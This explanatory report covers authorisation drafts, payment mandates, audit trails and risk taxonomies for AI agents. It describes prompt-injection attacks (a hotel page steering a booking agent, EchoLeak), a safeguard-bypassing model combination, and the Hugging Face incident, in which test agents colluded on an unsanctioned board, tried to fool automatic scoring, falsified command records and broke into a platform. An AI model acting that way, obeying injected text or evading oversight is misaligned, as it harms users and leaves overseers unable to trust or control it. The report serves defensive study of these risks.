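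Many service operators would rather store each answer for a while. King and colleagues suggest refreshing it every few minutes in sensitive settings and hourly in others. With a five-minute refresh, up to 100 calls could still get through. An hourly refresh would be useless for a 30-minute token, which would expire before the service checked again. Five-minute tokens would also reduce the maximum to 100 calls, but the agent would have to renew them every five minutes.

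In Hardt's design, the traveller's server notifies services when it revokes a token, so they don't have to keep checking whether the token is still valid. A service that misses the notice will accept the token until it expires. A token that grants access lasts at most an hour, but a credential that only identifies the agent can last 24 hours, and some services may admit agents on that alone. An agent making 20 calls a minute could make 1,200 calls in an hour and 28,800 in 24 hours.

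Chains make revocation slower. Jones and colleagues treat each exchange as a one-time event, so cancelling the first token does not automatically cancel the tokens that came from it. An authorisation server in another organisation might not check the first token's status either. It could accept that token in its 29th minute and issue a new one for another 30, which would stretch the 600 calls to almost 1,200. Hardt proposes that the traveller's server record which token led to which, so that it can follow the chain and revoke them all.

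The number of calls is only a rough guide to the harm. A batch of 600 calls might be mostly harmless searches, while a single call can buy a non-refundable ticket, and revoking the token afterwards does not get the money back.

### Two drafts called AAuth, and one about gateways

Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and the IETF has not adopted any of the proposals in this comparison as a standard. Two unrelated drafts share the name AAuth.

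Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 specification, now argues for a new protocol, AAuth. Under OAuth, an application usually registers with each authorisation server in advance, but an agent may need to use a service it has just discovered. In AAuth, each agent has its own key and signs every request, and the traveller chooses a "person server" to represent them. A service that requires permission gives the agent a signed statement of the access the agent needs. The agent takes this to the person server, which consults the traveller if necessary and returns a token tied to the agent's key.

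For the trip, the person server could handle the requests of both hired agents. It could refuse the second order if the requests included the amounts and it kept a total. But one server would then hold information about most of what the traveller's agents do, which would make it an attractive target for attackers. The draft reached version 11 in September 2026, but it is still one individual's work and has no formal standing at the IETF.

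The other *AAuth* (Rosenberg and White, 2025) is for people who phone a company and reach an AI agent, with no browser to show a consent screen. It would have the agent ask the caller for several personal details, such as a name, a date of birth and part of an official number. The authorisation server would issue a token only if all of them matched one customer. If the model changed a date of birth from 3 April to 4 March, the details would probably match no customer, and the server would refuse. This protects customers from a model's mistakes, but a caller who has stolen someone's details would still get through, as they might with a human call centre. The draft expired in April 2026.

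King and colleagues stay closer to OAuth. In their framework, organisations place gateways at their borders. A gateway authenticates both sides, checks the delegation chain and the local policy, and exchanges the caller's token for one that the other organisation accepts. The framework covers most of the right subjects but leaves the exact representation of delegation chains to a later version. The March 2026 draft was set to expire on 16 September. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a July draft from staff at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, also combines existing OAuth extensions, including ones for evidence of consent and for multi-step delegation.

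Extending OAuth is easier for companies that already use it and know their partners. Hardt's case for a new protocol is stronger for agents and services that have never met, though the protocol depends on people having person servers that services will trust. Services can keep their existing OAuth systems and adopt the new protocol in stages.

### Signed payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers only purchases, so it can be more exact. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, is built around mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. A checkout mandate goes to the merchant and concerns the goods, while a payment mandate goes to the companies that handle the money. Either can be open, setting conditions for a future purchase, or closed, approving one particular purchase.

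If the traveller wants the agent to buy a flight while they are asleep, the process is roughly as follows:

1. The agent drafts open mandates with conditions, such as a budget and a permitted card.
2. The traveller reviews and approves them on a "trusted surface", a screen whose software must not use a language model. The mandates include the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them.
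3. The agent finds a flight, and the merchant signs a checkout that states what it is selling and at what price.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that checkout.
5. The merchant and the provider of the payment credential each compare the purchase with the traveller's conditions, and refuse it if it does not fit.

The checks in step 5 must run in deterministic code, even if the merchant uses an AI agent to talk to customers. AP2's designers treat the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so the merchant does not have to rely on the agent's account of what the traveller wanted.

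AP2 also forbids an agent from using one budget twice. After presenting an open mandate, the agent may not present another unless it has received a rejection for the first. As written, this rule relies on the shopping agent to comply, and the designers do not trust that agent, so a careful payment company would also keep its own record of the mandates it has honoured.

Version 0.2 does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another. The traveller could get around this by signing a separate 500-euro mandate for each of the two hired agents. That would split the budget safely, but the traveller would need to know both agents in advance, and the first agent was supposed to find them.

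Google has since contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance (2026), which announced in April that it would develop agent payment specifications from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. The details may therefore change. Mandates and signed receipts can also show afterwards what each party approved, but they do not determine who bears the loss from an unauthorised purchase.

### Authorised agents that do the wrong thing

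Prompt injection is an attack that uses hidden instructions to turn an agent against its principal. It works because a language model processes its principal's instructions together with the text of a web page, and may follow instructions in the page instead. Suppose a hotel's page tells AI agents to book the most expensive non-refundable suite, and the room agent orders it for 480 euros. The booking service has no reason to refuse, because the agent's token covers hotel bookings, the price is within its share of the budget and the traveller has not withdrawn consent. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program tricked into misusing authority that it legitimately holds.

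Narrow authorisation limits the damage from such attacks. Rosenberg and White imagine a bank whose AI agent uses a service account with access to every customer's money. A caller persuades the agent to transfer funds out of a stranger's account, and the transfer succeeds because the service account permits it. If the agent instead held a token valid only for the caller's account, the bank's systems would reject the transfer even if the caller had persuaded the agent to attempt it. But while the agent is working for an honest customer, an attacker who reaches it through a web page or an email could still go after that customer's money.

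Task-level authorisation tries to record the purpose of a permission. In Hardt's AAuth, the agent can propose a "mission", a written description of the task and a list of tools, for the traveller to approve. The person server then compares later requests with the description and with what the agent has already done. Hardt notes that fixed rules can determine whether an agent may read certain data, but not whether a $10,000 flight is reasonable for a weekend trip. McGuinness had objected that AAuth did not clearly define where lasting authority for a task would be held, but dropped the objection once Hardt added missions (*AAuth Now Has a Mission Layer*).

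A mission to arrange a trip to Brazil would probably expose an agent that suddenly asked for medical records or tried to buy gift cards. It would be much less likely to expose the agent that booked the suite, because the suite is in the right city, on the right dates and within the budget. It also wouldn't stop the agent from misusing tools on its own machine. Hardt acknowledges that the list of approved tools only records what the person agreed to, because no party accountable under the protocol observes how the agent uses them.

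Someone also has to judge whether each request fits the mission. If the traveller does this, they read a justification written by the misled agent, and people who receive many such requests tend to approve them without much thought. Hardt expects that AI systems could take over some of this supervision. An AI supervisor doesn't get tired, but it also reads text that the agent wrote, which may include the instructions that misled the agent.

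AP2's conditions are harder to get around by persuasion, because ordinary code compares them with the merchant's signed checkout. But they are limited in what they can express. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Code can easily check the price and the number of tickets, but it can check "close to the main stage" only if merchants describe their seats in a format the software can process. And since the agent drafts the conditions, a misled agent could draft the wrong ones, and the traveller would have to notice the mistake.

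Precise conditions are useful only to the extent that organisations can agree on what they mean. Hardt is pessimistic and cites two earlier attempts at detailed, machine-readable permissions. One required clients and servers to agree on special terms for every kind of service, and adoption of the other stalled because the parties could not agree on what permissions meant across organisations. Shopping may well be an exception, because merchants and card companies already share terms for prices, currencies and products, but a shared vocabulary is much harder to imagine for a request like "find me a good doctor".

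For purchases that the traveller cannot undo, the most dependable safeguard at present is to ask for their approval again before the purchase goes through. AP2 has a mode for this, in which the user sees the final checkout, signed by the merchant, and approves that exact purchase. A traveller who read the screen would notice a non-refundable suite for 480 euros. However, the traveller has to be available and paying attention at that moment, which is partly what they were using the agent to avoid.

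## What can an audit trail establish after something goes wrong?

Suppose the traveller sleeps while the two hired agents place their orders, and wakes up to bookings for 1,300 euros instead of 1,000. To get the extra 300 euros back, the traveller has to find out who caused the overspending. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a very similar case, in which a user asks for a cheap flight and gets a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Three agents handled the request, one each for the user, a booking agency and an airline, and the user cannot tell which was at fault.

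All the companies involved probably keep logs. A log is an operator's own record of what its software did, and engineers use it mostly to find faults. An audit trail is a record that lets someone else check what happened without taking the operator's word for it. Here, the start-up in Singapore has a stake in what the record shows. If its log shows that its agent gave each hired agent a limit of 500 euros, the traveller can't know whether the start-up wrote that line before or after the dispute. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore want someone separate from the agent to keep the audit records.

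### Tracing an order back to the traveller

Their draft proposes four types of record. If the room agent placed the 700-euro order, the records might look like this:

| Record | What it would hold for the trip | Who could make it |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | The traveller's instruction in the original words, and anything the traveller approved later | The app in which the traveller typed it |
| Delegation | Who passed authority to whom, for what, up to what amount and until when | The start-up's agent, once for each agent it hired |
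| Authorisation transition | Each change in what an agent may do, and what triggered it | The authorisation server |
| Action | The order for 700 euros, and the permission the agent presented | The booking service |

Each record also needs a time, the identities of whoever acted and the person they acted for, a number shared by all records of this trip, and a reference to the previous record. An investigator could then trace the 700-euro order back through its delegation record to the traveller's instruction. If both delegation records show a limit of 1,000 euros, the start-up's agent failed to divide the budget. If the room agent's record shows 500, the room agent exceeded its limit and the booking service accepted an order it should have refused.

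The action record should come from the booking service because it receives the request itself. A misled or faulty room agent might describe its order incorrectly.

Even a complete trail would not settle who has to pay, and neither do AP2's signed mandates. Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents, but expects such records only to help people work out who should bear the loss. The start-up's contract might make it responsible for every agent it hires, regardless of which one made the mistake.

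### Hash chains and transparency logs

A hash function turns any text into a short code, and the same text always gives the same code. In a hash chain, each entry's code depends on the entry itself and on the previous code, so changing an old entry also changes the codes after it. *IETF Agent Audit Trail* (Cowper, 2026) describes a draft that would use such chains for agents' records.

To get each code, a toy version multiplies the previous code by 3, adds the amount in the new entry, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. The chain starts from 0. In the last column, the operator has secretly changed the first order from 600 euros to 300.

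| Entry | Calculation | Code | Code after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 1,000 | 3 × 0 + 1,000 = 1,000 | 30 | 30 |
| Order for 600 | 3 × 30 + 600 = 690 | 11 | 2 |
| Order for 700 | 3 × 11 + 700 = 733 | 54 | 27 |

Anyone who wrote down the last code, 54, can recalculate the chain from the altered log, get 27, and conclude that somebody changed an entry. The toy rule is easy to cheat, since an order for 697 euros gives the same code as one for 600. Engineers instead use hash functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.

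However, the operator could change an entry and then recalculate all the later codes, so the chain helps only if someone outside the company holds one of the original codes. A transparency log meets this need with an append-only list, ideally run by a separate organisation. The operator submits codes to the log as it goes along and receives a signed receipt for each.

Auditors don't have to download the whole list to check a receipt. Suppose the list contains four codes, A, B, C and D. The log's software hashes A with B, hashes C with D, and then hashes the two results together to get one code for the entire list. The log's operator signs and publishes that code. To prove that C is on the list, the operator supplies D and the combined code of A and B. An auditor who has C can do the remaining two calculations and compare the result with the published code. Each additional code in the proof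 doubles the size of the list it can cover, so a proof for a list of a million entries needs only about 20 codes. Auditors can also compare the published codes they have received, in case the operator has shown them different lists.

Kühlewind and Birkholz would combine such logs with attestation, which is signed evidence of which software produced a record and how that software was configured at the time. They also suggest registering records with several transparency logs where an attacker might compromise one.

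### Missing and false entries

Neither a hash chain nor a transparency log can show that the records are complete. If the start-up never records the 700-euro order, its chain ends at 11 and passes every check. A transparency log also can't show that the first entry was true. If the traveller's app wrongly recorded a limit of 2,000 euros, the log would preserve the error, and an auditor would conclude that nobody had overspent. A statement signed on the traveller's screen, such as an AP2 mandate, would help with the false limit but not with the missing order.

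Omissions are usually discovered because another party recorded the same event. The booking service would have a 700-euro order that appears nowhere in the start-up's log. For this reason, Kühlewind and Birkholz want users, agents and services each to produce their own records. They acknowledge that their design fails if a service refuses to record what happened, or if the operators in every role collude. Hiding a purchase completely would still be difficult because the traveller's bank has a record of the payment, but when an agent leaks a document, there may be no outside party with a record of it.

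### Joining records held by several companies

To compare the records, an auditor has to know which ones belong to the same trip, so every request between companies would have to include the trip's shared number. Many engineers already use such numbers to follow requests through their own systems, but the existing formats don't include delegation or changes in authorisation.

If one operator drops the number, the trail breaks. Sweeney (2026), an engineer replying to the proposal on a mailing list, asked for guidance on how delegation chains fit together when some steps use cookies or API keys instead of OAuth. Such mixed chains will probably be common, because many people still give agents their own passwords. Without a shared number, the auditor has to match times and amounts, which might work for a single 700-euro order but not for thousands of searches.

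The shared number also has the same privacy drawback as any identifier an agent uses everywhere. Even a transparency log that holds only codes reveals that something happened and when. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting the number so that only certain auditors can read it, using different identifiers for different services, or replacing the list of earlier agents with an opaque identifier at a company's border. Each of these protects the traveller but makes the auditor depend on whoever holds the key or knows what the identifier stands for.

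Companies also face conflicting duties about how long to keep records. The EU's AI Act requires them to keep the logs of high-risk AI systems for at least six months, while EU data protection law bars them from keeping personal data longer than necessary. An agent that books holidays would probably not count as high-risk, so its operator could delete the logs sooner. If the start-up deletes its delegation records after 30 days and the traveller disputes the charge on day 45, the booking service can still show which agent placed the order, but may not be able to show what limit it was supposed to follow.

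A partial solution is to register only a hash of each conversation and store the text elsewhere. The company can later delete the text without damaging the log, but the hash can then only confirm a copy that somebody else kept. Hashing is also weak protection for short, predictable entries, because someone can find a price by hashing every plausible price until one matches. Adding a secret random number to each entry before hashing it, as in selective disclosure, prevents this. Kühlewind and Birkholz leave the rules on redaction and retention to a later document.

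### The AUDIT session

In May 2026, Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* asked the IETF for a session on these problems, with the aim of forming a working group. Kühlewind argued that system logs, tracing tools and authorisation frameworks each capture part of what happened, but that no common method links them across organisations. Most of the work would extend existing protocols, and the main addition would be a shared data model for the records. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, but gave AUDIT a session at its November meeting in San Francisco.

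The IETF agenda set aside 90 minutes, starting with the scope of the work and the difference between logging and auditing, followed by three use cases: ordinary users, companies setting up cloud services, and conversations in audio and text. The organisers then presented the draft charter and opened the floor for half an hour. In an earlier version, circulated in May, they had promised extensions to protocols such as HTTP and OAuth and advice on running audit systems with privacy in mind. The agenda barred presentations of draft solutions, so the discussion was about whether the IETF should take on the problem and how to define it.

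The IETF uses sessions like this to gauge interest, and its leadership decides separately whether to create a working group. The agenda ended with questions to the participants and next steps, but it does not record their answers. In September the architecture was still an individual draft with no formal standing. One of its competitors, *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), proposed five types of audit, several categories of auditor and a standard package of evidence for regulators. That version was due to expire on 24 November.

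### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI did not know at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The incident is a good test of audit trails because outsiders later examined an unusually large set of records. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, and published the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

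OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but METR found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. In July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* had summarised OpenAI's account as agents trying to steal solutions to the test, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it.

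METR had two richer sources than network logs, which alone could hardly have settled motive. One was a copy of the message board, with about 1.2 million entries, many of them fragments of larger files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do.

METR could check the transcripts for omissions because it also had the messages from the board. The investigators picked 100 of those messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. From the results, they estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90 percent. Hugging Face's team separately reconstructed about 17,600 actions from its own logs.

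The records also had serious weaknesses. The transcripts did not include times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, agents had made the record show a different command from the one that ran. All the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler cases. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had gained administrator access to the computers that hosted it. METR considers it unlikely that they changed the board's contents in any important way, but cannot rule it out.

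People also could not have read all this material in the time available. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. METR gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The agents doing the reading made mistakes, and one summarised a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. METR saw no sign that they lied, but was not confident it would have noticed. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) call using AI the only logical choice under the circumstances, but raise the same doubt. The analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which few travellers with a 300-euro dispute could afford.

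### Who was allowed to look

Three investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. OpenAI set the period they could examine and limited them to seven agreed questions. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion went, or whether the agents' behaviour was part of a broader pattern. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted the computing credits.

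The choice of records mattered as much as the questions asked. For METR's first two visits, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts selected by whether the agent had used the message board. METR says each return visit substantially deepened its understanding. An auditor with no right to request more records would have had to publish weaker findings based on the earlier transcripts.

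Some readers rejected the word "independent". One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong, argued that OpenAI had broad editorial control because it could redact the text and refuse future access. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the National Transportation Safety Board has after accidents in the United States. METR stands by its conclusions, but disclosed that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some decisions during drafting and redaction.

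The reader's objection is a strong reason to investigate other questions but a weaker reason to distrust METR's answers, because METR's report describes conduct that embarrassed OpenAI and explains its own gaps at length. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers more ground. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike and others to validate that report's key findings, but it also chose those reviewers.

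Technical standards can do little about this, because the power to demand records has to come from a law or a contract. Kühlewind and Birkholz allow for an auditor from a separate organisation that does not have to trust the agent, and Sato's draft specifies what a regulator would receive, but neither gives anyone that power. After the break-in, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation, but a company could refuse.

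### What better standards would have changed

Better identity standards would have made the agents easier to tell apart. The agents made up their own names on the message board, and the investigators at first mistook part of one name for a phase of a project. If each agent had signed its messages with its own workload credential, METR could have linked every message to one agent without searching the transcripts. Tying credentials to private keys would also have made other people's credentials less useful to agents that obtained them. But signatures would not have kept the agents off the board, because using it required only the ordinary permissions OpenAI had given them for installing software.

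Audit standards could have removed some of the doubt about tampering. If OpenAI had registered hashes of the transcripts and board entries with an outside log as the agents produced them, METR would have had reliable timestamps and could have checked whether anyone altered the records before 20 July. Hashes would not have exposed the falsified commands, because a hash can show that an entry is unchanged but not that it was accurate. To detect those, OpenAI would have had to record each command where it took effect, outside the agents' reach.

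Agents on the board gave each other work. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found 9 that had received assignments originating with a single coordinating agent. Under the proposed standards, an agent that hires another through an approved channel leaves a delegation record. But these agents had improvised their own channel, so even under these standards, investigators would still have had to reconstruct the assignments from the messages.

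These records could have stopped the attack only if a person or program had been checking them as it happened. Kühlewind and Birkholz limit their architecture to establishing the facts afterwards and leave live enforcement out of scope. METR also had the advantage that one company had run nearly all the agents and could hand over nearly all the transcripts. After the trip to Brazil, the traveller would have to ask the start-up, two other operators and a booking service for their records, and each might have a reason to refuse.

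## What do risk taxonomies contribute, and can they serve as rules?

Suppose the start-up, the two other operators and the booking service all hand over their records, which show that the start-up's agent gave both hired agents the full 1,000-euro limit. Someone still has to decide whether the start-up should have known better. The delegation standards don't settle this, because its agent obeyed the narrowing rule. A risk taxonomy might help, since the start-up could have learned from it before the trip that agents can overspend together. Afterwards, an auditor or a judge could compare the start-up's precautions with the recommended ones.

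### From a named risk to a sanction

A list of risks protects people only if someone acts on it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines a risk factor as a condition that makes a failure more likely, and a failure mode as the specific way in which the system fails. Prevention controls interrupt the path from risk factor to failure. Recovery controls limit the damage once a failure has begun, and assurance activities test whether the controls work. The table applies this model to the overspending and adds a sanction, which the model does not include.

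| Step | What it could mean for the trip |
|---|---|
| Risk factor | Two agents spend from one budget, and neither sees the other's orders |
| Failure mode | Together they spend more than the traveller allowed |
| Prevention control | Services check a shared running total before they accept an order |
| Recovery control | The traveller gets an alert and can cancel within an hour |
| Assurance activity | A tester places two large orders at the same moment and confirms that only one goes through |
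| Sanction | An operator that fails the test may not take bookings until it has fixed the fault |

Reid and colleagues offer a selection of controls for each failure but deliberately prescribe none, so the organisation deploying the agent weighs their cost against the stakes. This is sensible for a guide, since an agent that sorts holiday photos needs fewer precautions than one that pays invoices. But it also lets the organisation choose its own standard and judge whether it has complied.

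### One failure in four taxonomies

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common flaws in web software, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. More than 100 experts worked on the list, which OWASP (2025) describes as a starting point for people who build, defend and make decisions about agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) names a real incident for six of the ten categories. For "agent goal hijack", it cites EchoLeak, in which text hidden in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot send out confidential data without the user clicking on anything. The four categories with no named incident include the two that most directly concern several agents, insecure communication between agents and cascading failures.

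Alongside the list, *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) recommends strict limits on tools, signed messages between agents, and throttles that stop a failure from spreading. A companion scoring system from OWASP helps an organisation decide whether to keep an agent, restrict its features or withdraw it, though the organisation still makes the decision.

The *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*, by Madkour, Newman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, followed in February 2026. It starts from the premise that methods centred on a single model cannot adequately address agents, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). The profile supplements NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations. Under the framework's Measure function, organisations are meant to find suitable ways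 to measure their AI risks and document those they cannot measure. The evaluations most organisations use do not reliably detect collusion or other behaviour that emerges between agents, as the vendor Speeki notes in its blog post *Measuring agentic AI risk*. The profile therefore treats systems of several agents as a separate problem, as Speeki's *Multi-agent systems* explains.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the agents' goals and describes three kinds of failure. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, and conflict is the same failure among agents with different goals. Collusion is cooperation where people want agents to compete, as in a market. Seven risk factors can lead to these failures, including private information, feedback loops and the difficulty of making credible commitments. The taxonomy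 is mainly for researchers, and leaves out any risk that would arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. It has already influenced *The AI risk repository* (2024), a large database of AI risks, which has a multi-agent category with the same three failures.

Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, focus on the accounts, keys and credentials that AI systems use inside companies. Their AI-Identity Risk Taxonomy has 37 risks in eight domains by their count, although their table lists 39. The linked Machine Identity Governance Taxonomy groups the controls into six domains, from issuing an agent's identity to complying with the laws of several countries. Kurtz and Krawiecka rate the severity of each risk. They call passwords and keys that nobody ever changes "critical", partly because state-backed hackers have already exploited them, and the concentration of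 data centres in a few regions "medium". They acknowledge that these ratings are expert judgements not yet tested against large-scale incident data.

| Taxonomy | What it examines | Main users | Nearest place for the overspending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | An application that uses agents | Builders, defenders and decision-makers | Identity and privilege abuse, or cascading failures |
| Berkeley profile | How an organisation manages its agents' risks | Organisations that use NIST's framework | Its guidance on systems of several agents |
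| Hammond and colleagues | Interactions between agents | Researchers | Miscoordination, with private information as the risk factor |
| Kurtz and Krawiecka | Machine identities in a company | Policymakers, regulators and practitioners | Cross-system privilege accumulation |

Few of these matches are good. OWASP's privilege abuse category covers agents that gain more authority than they should have, but each hired agent stayed within the limit it received. Cascading failures fit no better. SC Media reports that OWASP associates them with rapid spread and feedback loops, while the mistake on the trip led to only two bookings. Kurtz and Krawiecka's category comes closer because it describes permissions that are acceptable individually but add up to access that nobody approved. However, they have in mind a single agent that collects permissions from several systems, so a company that checked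 each agent separately would still miss the problem.

Miscoordination fits best if both hired agents were trying to keep the trip within budget. If the room agent's operator earned a commission on expensive rooms, its agent may have had a different goal, and Hammond and colleagues would probably call the failure a conflict. The orders and the loss would be the same in either case, so to tell the two apart, an auditor would need to know how each operator makes its money, which the audit records probably wouldn't show.

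The hotel page with hidden instructions is much easier to classify. OWASP would call it agent goal hijack. Kurtz and Krawiecka classify it as indirect prompt injection and rate it critical. Hammond and colleagues would leave it out because it works just as well on an agent that acts alone. Security specialists largely agree about attacks like this one, but they have less to offer on the overspending, which had no attacker. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), designed for auditors, has a category for agentic AI, but its developers found few frameworks to link that category to, all published in 2025 and 2026.

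### When every agent passes its own check

The overspending is hard to classify partly because testing either hired agent alone would have revealed nothing wrong. Reid and colleagues conclude that governance has to target the whole system of interacting agents. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) likewise warns that safety tests of single agents cannot predict collusion, cascading failures or leaks between agents.

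Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers tried to get two language models to write vulnerable code. Claude 3 Opus was capable enough but refused harmful requests. A version of Llama 2 with its safeguards bypassed complied but was less capable. Each succeeded less than 3 percent of the time alone. When the researchers gave the difficult but harmless-looking parts of the task to Claude and the harmful but easy parts to Llama, they succeeded 43 percent of the time. The researchers combined the models deliberately, but Hammond and colleagues argue that agents can also do great harm together when each faithfully serves its own principal.

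Several hotels' pricing agents, for example, may learn that matching each other's high prices pays better than undercutting them. Travellers then pay more, though each agent has done what its hotel asked. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sets out to adapt the methods people have long used against cartels, including sanctions. Sanctions don't transfer easily, because an agent has no career to lose and its operator can replace it in minutes. A fine would have to fall on the hotel, which may not have known what its agent had learned.

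Lending is another case, as de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero argue in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026). Their study, published in September by the AI lab of the bank Santander, simulates 200 software components that decide on loan applications. The applicants come from two groups that are equally creditworthy. One group has short credit histories, so the components' estimates for its members are less certain. Each component subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

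adjusted score = estimated creditworthiness − λ × uncertainty

Here λ is the component's degree of caution. The uncertainty is 0.30 for people with long credit histories and 0.65 for people with short ones. Suppose two applicants, one from each group, both have an estimate of 0.5. When λ is 0.3, the applicant with the long history scores 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.41, and the other scores 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.305. When λ is 1, they score 0.20 and −0.15. The difference between their scores is 0.35 × λ, so it grows as caution increases.

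Each component had to pass a fairness check, which tested only whether applicants with the same adjusted score received the same decision. All 200 components passed every time, even as they grew more cautious in response to a shared signal about loan losses. Over 400 steps, the difference between the two groups' approval rates grew on average from 5 to 41 percentage points across 20 runs. De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero had set a limit of 5 points, which they chose for the simulation and has no legal meaning. They then added a monitor that tracked approval rates across all the components and reduced some components' authority whenever the difference exceeded the limit. With the monitor, the difference stayed at 5.2 points.

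These numbers are weak evidence about real banks. The applicants were synthetic, and the components followed simple formulas rather than using language models. The monitor had immediate access to the true difference, whereas a bank would face delays and incomplete information about who belongs to which group. The study also did not estimate what the monitor's interventions would cost the bank. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues state most of these limits and present the simulation as an illustration of a mechanism.

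The simulation is also weaker evidence about groups of agents than it first appears. Every component penalised uncertainty, so any one of them alone would have disadvantaged the same applicants, and a tester could have found this by comparing that component's approval rates for the two groups. The study therefore shows that a poorly chosen check can miss discrimination. The overspent trip illustrates the general problem better because no check on the room agent alone could reveal what the transport agent was spending.

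In a second simulation, the researchers compared an alarm that counted prohibited actions with one that looked for any change in the overall pattern of decisions. The second alarm gave a median warning of 65 steps before a violation, compared with 12 for the first. But the researchers had designed the simulation so that harmless decisions shifted before harmful ones, which favoured the second alarm.

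The study's list of failure types may be more useful than its numbers. In one of the six types, individually valid permissions combine into an unauthorised chain of actions, which describes the double 1,000-euro limit better than most categories in the four taxonomies. The proposed remedies include mapping which agents depend on each other, monitoring their combined results, and having a way to reduce their authority quickly.

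All of this assumes that an institution can see its agents' important actions and block them. A bank can arrange that for its own agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish this situation from a shared platform where several organisations have agreed on rules, and from the open internet, where no central authority governs the agents. At each stage, any single organisation can control less. In the trip example, the card issuer could still watch the total because all the money passes through it. It is harder to see who could notice that fifty unrelated lenders' agents were all turning down the same people.

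Such patterns are more likely when agents from different companies run on the same model and share its flaws, and Gradient Institute (2025) lists "monoculture collapse" among multi-agent failures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes multi-agent stability in its ten principles for managing agents' risks, but notes that work on multi-agent systems is still at the research stage and that no single actor can ensure that agents are trustworthy.

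### From voluntary list to standard of care

Ruan accepts that existing frameworks are broadly adequate for pipelines inside one organisation, but argues that internet-wide agent societies need institutions as well as lists of risks. Most of the advice above assumes an organisation with someone responsible for following it. Kurtz and Krawiecka, for instance, want every agent to have a designated human owner. Someone who runs an OpenClaw agent at home has no risk department and may never have heard of OWASP. Reid and colleagues observe that such users can approve their own use.

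Even a company that knows the list can ignore it without penalty, or adopt it only on paper. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues warn that an institution could produce all the documents their design requires without the substance behind them. Ruan's objection is strongest for home users. It is weaker for the start-up and the booking service, which are ordinary companies with managers, contracts and customers, and which mainly lack a reason to comply.

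Other institutions could supply that reason. A booking platform could require operators to show test results for certain risks before their agents can place orders, and an operator that refused would lose the business. An insurer could set similar terms. A court could use a taxonomy to decide whether a company had been careless. Liability often depends on whether someone failed to take reasonable care against a harm they should have expected, and Hammond and colleagues note that courts have so far said little about what developers and users should expect from agents. Once a well-known list describes a risk and a remedy, a company will find it harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

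Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, refers to NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework as a safe harbour, according to Kurtz and Krawiecka, which means that following the framework gives a company some legal protection. A company that ignores the framework loses only that protection. The law may also reward paperwork, because the framework's Measure function lets organisations document the risks they cannot measure. A company could perhaps record that it has no way to test how its agents behave with strangers' agents, deploy them anyway, and still claim to have followed the framework.

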